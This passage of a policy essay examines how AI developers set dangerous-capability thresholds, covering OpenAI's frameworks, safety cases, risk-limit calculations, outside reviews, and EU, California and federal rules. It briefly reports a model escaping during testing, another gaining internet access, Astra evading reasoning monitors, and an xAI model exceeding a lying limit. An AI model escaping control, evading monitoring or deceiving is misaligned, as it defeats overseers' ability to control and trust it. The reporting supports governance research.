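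OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release Astra. Forlini reports that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company judge the safeguards, though it does not show that they were inadequate.

### Rules that start before a threshold

On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the new version when it released Astra.

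The existing framework mostly sets out what OpenAI must do before it releases a model, but the July breach happened during testing. A capability threshold also cannot help when the developer has not recognised the danger. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

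OpenAI has partly corrected this weakness. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since GPT-5.6 Sol already exists, the threshold is not set above current capabilities. OpenAI also does not have to show that a new model could cause a catastrophe before the monitoring applies.

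In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that the company should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Aviation and nuclear power use something similar.

A developer using thresholds can usually continue unless it finds that a model may be dangerous, whereas a safety case requires it to show that continuing is acceptable, even if no model has crossed a threshold. That could remove much of the incentive to set thresholds high or interpret test results generously. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in other industries. A company that writes and approves its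 own safety cases could also be as lenient with them as with thresholds.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause was again a response to an incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, and not to a model reaching a threshold.

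These measures add to the Preparedness Framework but do not replace its definitions of High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it also kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Nothing above Critical

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes Critical as the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and the company has not added a higher one. A future model could be far better at hacking than Astra without crossing another cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI would still have to judge that its safeguards were sufficient, and a stronger model might need better ones. But the framework doesn't specify how much further hacking ability can grow before OpenAI must stop again.

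On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like a higher limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures. The proposal is for shared standards and does not add a level to OpenAI's framework. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) is sarcastic about the warning because Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow AI down.

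Earlier that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Like OpenAI's new monitoring rule, the waiting period applies whether or not a model has been found to have reached a dangerous capability.

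## How could an outsider tell whether a threshold is too high?

A threshold is too high if a model can cause an unacceptable amount of harm while still below it. OpenAI's top cybersecurity level could therefore still be too high, even though it turned out that a real model can reach it. To judge that, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and no one can work that out from the abilities of existing models.

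### Starting from the harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that developers choose a risk threshold first. This is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm they are willing to accept. The capability threshold then follows in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is tolerable, for example as a number of expected deaths a year.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the path from an AI model's help to the harm and estimates how likely each step is.
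3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and put the capability threshold there.

Older industries already have such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its chance of killing a member of the public is more than one in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

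These industries usually compare an estimate of the risk directly with the limit. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that. They recommend using the limit mainly to help set capability thresholds, and only alongside other considerations such as expert judgment.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to release a deadly pathogen. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

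20 × 0.1% × 100,000 = 2,000 a year

Now suppose that every group uses a model that multiplies its chance of success by u, the uplift. Expected deaths rise to 2,000 × u, so the model adds 2,000 × (u − 1). If society will tolerate 1,000 extra expected deaths a year in return for the model's benefits, the threshold belongs where

2,000 × (u − 1) = 1,000

which gives u = 1.5. A developer that set its threshold at an uplift of 5 would permit up to 8,000 extra deaths a year, eight times the limit. The critics would be right about that threshold.

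But if each group's chance of success without AI is 0.01% instead, expected deaths without the model fall to 200 a year and the tolerable uplift rises to 6. The same threshold of 5 now permits only 800 extra deaths, which makes it cautious. Attacks on this scale are too rare for anyone to calculate the chance of success from past cases, and two careful people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten.

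Other assumptions matter too. Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest as they were at the start.

| What changes | Tolerable uplift | Is a threshold of 5 too high? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | Yes |
| The chance of success without AI is 0.01% | 6 | No |
| Only one group in five can get the model's help | 3.5 | Yes |
| The model encourages more people to try, so there are 25 attempts a year | 1.2 | Yes |
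| Society will tolerate 10,000 extra deaths | 6 | No |

The third row illustrates a warning from Koessler and colleagues, who thought in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely that was. A company that does this may set its threshold too low, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. The critics allege the opposite, that thresholds are too high. The fourth row shows that a fuller estimate can also make the threshold stricter, since a model may increase the number of attackers as well as their skill.

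An outsider who doesn't know the chance of success can still run the calculation backwards. With a limit of 1,000 extra deaths, a threshold of 5 is exactly right if the chance of success without AI is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. People who disagree about whether the threshold is too high are therefore disagreeing about whether the chance is greater than that, though they may not be able to settle it.

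The example also shows why an uplift means little by itself. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic set 2.8× as the highest acceptable uplift in the scores of written plans. If the same limit applied to the chance of a successful attack, it would permit 3,600 extra deaths a year under the first assumption about the base chance and 360 under the second. Because the trial scored plans, an outsider would also have to know how much a better plan improves an attacker's chances.

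### How much risk is tolerable?

No calculation can determine the limit. Some regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving, or have weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country.

Copying an existing limit would not tell us where to set one for AI, because the existing limits differ enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable annual probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the loosest limit allows only about one expected death every thousand years. With that limit, the tolerable uplift in the example would be 1.0000005, so a model that gave attackers any measurable help would exceed the threshold.

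Regulators wrote these limits for activities such as transporting dangerous goods. The benefits of AI may be far greater, so AI may need limits based on its own harms and benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears that risk.

Whoever sets the limit also has to define what counts towards it. A limit that covers 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A baseline that includes rivals' models encourages the race to the bottom that Anthropic wanted to avoid in 2023.

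AI developers have supplied only part of such a limit. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. In a separate framework written for legal compliance, Anthropic counts more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion of damage, as large-scale harm. Google DeepMind gives no figure. These definitions cover severity, but none of the companies states the highest probability of such harm it would accept. An outsider therefore can't calculate where the capability threshold should be, even with a perfect risk model.

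### What reviewers found

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, September 2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic had not justified those numbers, and asked why the line should not be 10,000 or 100,000 deaths. A company could argue for a higher death toll to place its model in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh did not accuse Anthropic of this, but recommended setting the thresholds for higher safety levels much more conservatively, with a larger safety buffer. Anthropic has since replaced that policy several times, but later reviewers have found the same lack of justification across the industry.

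The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, depending on how fully the company had addressed it, and published their reasons. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

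Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One part of the review covered how companies analyse risk and set their thresholds. There the median was 17%, and OpenAI scored highest with 28%. Several of the findings are about the missing steps between a tolerable risk and a capability threshold:

- No company expressed its tolerance for risk as a combination of severity and probability.
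- No company described a process for choosing that tolerance.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating thresholds as numbers instead of phrases such as "meaningful uplift".
- No company scored above 10% for giving a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.
- No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within its tolerance.

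Google DeepMind scored highest on the last point, at 50%, because it explained why models at particular levels needed particular degrees of security. This explanation gives a reason for the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place.

These results do not show that the thresholds are too high. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good. They acknowledge that a company could score well while "setting those thresholds too high to catch dangerous capabilities before deployment". A company could also score badly with a threshold that is too low. A company that gives no reason for its threshold may still have set it at a sensible level, but outsiders would have to trust that it had.

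Low scores don't prove that companies are hiding something, either. A company that had adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry on every criterion would have scored 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted good governance methods that already exist, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The lack of such methods is a fair defence for a company that can't derive its threshold precisely, but the company can still describe its reasoning or give a rough range.

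The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reached a similar view in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Reviewers found that companies were failing to meet basic requirements, including measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. According to the evidence collected for that edition, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its thresholds. The institute also quoted Anthropic's admission that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

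For the newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Four of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had no published framework to assess. Among the others, thresholds were still "rarely quantitative", so the public had little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice.

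| Developer | SaferAI: whole framework, 2025 | SaferAI: analysing risk and setting thresholds, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

Anthropic's framework has the highest overall score, but OpenAI and Meta scored higher on the section about thresholds. A good overall rating is therefore weak evidence that a company has justified its thresholds.

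The two reviews are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own panel chose the grades. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it ranked third. The 2025 scores are for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates version 3.0. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Numbers without reasons

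A numerical threshold is easier to check than a vague one, but it can be as arbitrary. xAI's August 2025 framework requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had not tied this number to any particular threat. An outsider can't judge whether 1 in 20 is too high without knowing what an attacker could do with the answers the models still give.

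Still, publishing a number exposes a company to criticism that vague wording avoids. Outsiders could see that xAI's coding model had exceeded the company's limit on lying because xAI had named a test and a score. The draft framework that xAI published in February 2025 also contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, and that the final framework in August no longer included them. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but nobody outside the company could have noticed this if the draft hadn't included numbers.

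Google DeepMind's thresholds also became harder to check in 2025. In February, its threshold for accelerating AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. In September, the company replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Outsiders can test, at least roughly, whether progress has doubled, but they have to rely on the company to decide what counts as substantial. Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for less precise thresholds in several areas, although Google DeepMind described the revision as sharpening its definitions.

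### What an outsider cannot see

Even developers lack some of the information needed for a risk model. They know what their models can do and how people use them, governments have intelligence about who might attack and with what resources, and members of the public have neither. Koessler and colleagues list this split between developers and governments among the reasons estimates of AI risk are so poor.

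Developers also keep some of their thresholds private. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic kept a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would call for stronger protections, and shared it only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Meta's April 2026 framework explains how scores on hacking tests determine a model's risk level, but the Future of Life Institute found no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons. For these weapons, Meta promises automated tests, expert attacks on the model and studies with people, but doesn't disclose which results would count as dangerous.

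Published results can be incomplete too. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it might give unredacted versions of what it publishes to vetted outside testers or government agencies, but everyone else has to judge the model from the redacted versions.

Outsiders will find it hardest to judge how thoroughly testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. If testers miss some of those abilities, even a correctly chosen threshold can be too high in practice. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 1.5, the right level in the worked example, but its testers bring out only half of the extra help the model could give. A model with a true uplift of 2 will then appear to have an uplift of 1.5, so the developer will act only when the model is adding 2,000 expected deaths a year, twice the limit.

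Companies vary widely in how well they explain how their testing would match the efforts of a realistic attacker. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. Even well-described testing can be inadequate. Kasirzadeh pointed out that expert attacks on a model depend on the testers' skill and creativity, which may fall short of a real attacker's. Outsiders can seldom check the testing themselves, since no company scored above 25% for letting them examine or shape its test methods, and only Anthropic reached 50% for letting them repeat its tests.

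Trials with human participants would measure uplift more directly, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model it assessed. The institute also couldn't verify what companies reported and had to assume it was true. When a company discloses little, reviewers can't tell whether its work is poor or whether it is doing good work that it hasn't disclosed.

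### Would exact thresholds help attackers?

Developers have reasons for some of this secrecy. Meta describes the scenarios it worries about but withholds the detailed steps to balance transparency against security. A list of the tasks where a model would help most could show an attacker which parts of making a weapon are hardest and where to look for assistance. Publishing test questions could also spoil the test, since later models may be trained on the answers.

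These are good reasons to keep the dangerous details private, but not everything else. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a company will tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, or that it considers an uplift of 1.5 too high. The security argument is also weak for thresholds on AI research, because knowing how much progress must speed up to cross them doesn't help anyone build a weapon. xAI already publicly names five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which it restricts its models' help, and Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry.

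A better objection to publishing a full derivation is that it may give a false impression of rigour. Risk limits give companies an incentive to produce low estimates of risk. In the worked example, a company that wanted a higher threshold could raise it from 1.5 to 6 just by choosing the lower chance of success. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts to judge different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. An expert who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate. Publication also helps, because critics can challenge a convenient assumption only if they know the company has made it.

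When details really are too dangerous to publish, a company can show them to trusted outsiders in confidence. Anthropic did this with its list of weapons-related capabilities, and METR saw confidential material for its review of Anthropic's research threshold. This helps the public only if the outsiders are free to say publicly that a threshold is too high. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's report but did not. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a score of zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers publish.

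## Do laws say where thresholds must be set?

The European Union and California both let developers choose their own thresholds for how dangerous a model may be before the developer must act, although a government could set these itself. Their rules mostly cover how developers explain their thresholds, change them and keep to them.

This approach goes back to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK government, the companies that signed the summit's commitments agreed to publish frameworks explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The law firm Freshfields wrote that each company would name its own thresholds. The companies agreed to take advice on these from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

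The UK government announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. A year later, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies were still doing most of this work. They objected that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and saw no reason to treat AI companies differently.

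### The EU's unreached tier

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a rule about where thresholds must be set. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For each major risk, signatories normally have to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. These must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model".

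Suppose a developer has three tiers and its best model is at the second. The third tier satisfies the rule, but if the next model reaches it, the developer has to add a fourth. This keeps the developer from running out of thresholds as its models improve, but it also means that critics who find a threshold the current model does not trigger have found something the Code requires in every framework.

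The rule does not specify how far away the unreached tier may be. A developer could comply by setting a tier just above its model's current capabilities or one that no model will reach for twenty years. METR wrote sample tiers for developers to adapt and noted that the Code did not prescribe the wording of tiers.

Other parts of the Code make a remote tier harder to defend. The developer must justify its tiers, explain how they keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. If the next tier is very distant, the developer would have to forecast a very long wait or give a forecast that might soon prove wrong because of its own progress. Whatever the tier, it may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

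A developer can run out of tiers quickly, as OpenAI's case shows. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its legal framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the third repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. By September OpenAI had found that Astra was Critical, which would put the model in the top tier. The framework therefore has no unreached tier left for cyberattacks, unless OpenAI has since added a fourth or has one in the full version it must give the EU's AI Office.

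### California's rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, contains no capability threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of these developers must publish and comply with a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

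The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. But the law, like the companies' own definitions of severe harm, gives no maximum probability.

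It is stricter about the baseline. Information that a model provides does not count towards the risk if people could find much the same information elsewhere, but other AI models of this kind don't count as an alternative source. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous help because a rival's model already gives it, an excuse that Meta's "uniquely enable" test allows.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill required developers to disclose whether a model had reached any of their risk thresholds. But the enacted text refers only to "results", so what a developer must disclose is more open to dispute.

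| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the thresholds? | The developer | The developer |
| Does it fix a level? | No, but one tier must be above the model | No |
| Must the developer justify the level? | Yes | No, but it must describe how it defines its thresholds |
| What if the developer changes its framework? | It must explain the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it | It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
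| What if the developer breaks its own framework? | It may fail to show compliance with the AI Act | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both states.

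### Two accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain protections against misbehaviour. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring those protections at the High capability level.

OpenAI said that only models able to work independently for long periods needed the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company's indirect tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and said the company should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public finding has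 followed.

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the High threshold required, but not about whether to apply it. OpenAI had applied the High label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. If it had declared the model below High, the Midas Project could not have made this accusation. SB 53 therefore gives companies a legal reason to avoid precautionary designations, on top of the commercial pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

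The second accusation came in September, after Astra's release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned a tier from its new legal framework to any major model since May. The Midas Project counted at least three violations that year. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra Critical.

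For cyberattacks, the missing tier makes little difference, because anyone can match Critical to the third tier. It matters more for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by programs that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that Astra could sometimes evade such monitoring when testers told it to. Without a published tier, outsiders can't tell whether the company thinks Astra has reached the second tier.

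OpenAI could argue that it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It also describes its loss-of-control tiers as mostly exploratory, and has defined none for harmful manipulation, the fourth category. But SB 53 separately requires developers to publish a summary of the results of any assessment they make under their own frameworks. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary of the results.

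California's known investigation of OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face breach, not a threshold. The California Department of Justice announced in September that the state had demanded information from OpenAI as part of a formal inquiry into the breach (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the breach, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

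### Does the law reward vague promises?

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. It can set a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon, or describe it so vaguely that nobody can prove a model has crossed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor. A company picks a voluntary plan, may change it as needed, and only has to avoid violating it or lying about it.

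xAI's limit on lying shows how this could work. The company released a coding model that exceeded the limit in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If a company covered by the law did the same today, it could face a penalty because it had published a number. A company that had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low" could release an equally dishonest model with much less risk.

A company can also put its firmer promises in a document separate from its official legal framework. OpenAI has made the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under SB 53, and it says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. The February accusation was about a promise in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that the law no longer requires it to keep such promises, though it is still prohibited from making misleading statements about how it manages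 catastrophic risk.

The small penalty limits this incentive. If the required safeguards cost $100 million, as in the earlier invented example, a company that cared only about penalties would save money by skipping them unless the state could prove more than 100 violations. A fine that small gives a company little reason either to follow its framework or to weaken it. Companies probably worry more about an investigation or bad publicity, and a specific promise exposes them to both.

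Ziosi defends California's approach as "trust but verify". AI changes so fast that a threshold written into law might soon be wrong, and the companies have much of the expertise needed to choose one. The state therefore lets them design their own rules, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks what they claim. The report presents SB 53 as a first step that will give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

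Disclosure has already made it easier to check whether companies keep their promises. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no power to demand documents, could compare OpenAI's published rules with its published results and force the company to answer. Companies must also give reasons for material changes, so a company that raises a threshold just before a release has to disclose and explain the change within 30 days.

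But in California, disclosure is much less help to someone who thinks a threshold is too high. A company that follows a bad framework has complied with that part of the law. The Attorney General might have a case if the company had misled the public about the danger, but the law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith. The EU Code gives its regulator more to examine, because a developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. However, much of this explanation goes to the AI Office and may never reach the public.

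### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026 to give the federal government a larger role in regulating AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

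| Bill | What distinguishes it | Who would probably set the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Developers for their own frameworks, and the regulator when it decides whether to block a model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | The regulator, through the standard it uses to approve models |
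| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | The regulator |

The last column is an inference from the powers each bill would create. A regulator could still adopt the companies' thresholds, particularly at first, when it has few experts. The FRONTIER Act already centred on companies' frameworks when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements.

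The MONITOR Act would change the problem most because it is a licensing law that would require approval for every advanced model, whether or not its developer has found it dangerous. A company would therefore gain nothing by setting its own threshold high. The law would still have to define "advanced", but it could use something easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

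Under a licensing system, regulators would still have to decide how much danger to accept, using the same poor estimates of risk that companies have now. They could also set the limit too high, especially if they depended on the companies for evidence. Newman and colleagues want universities, standards bodies and civil society groups, as well as governments, to help set thresholds. They don't count industry bodies as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.
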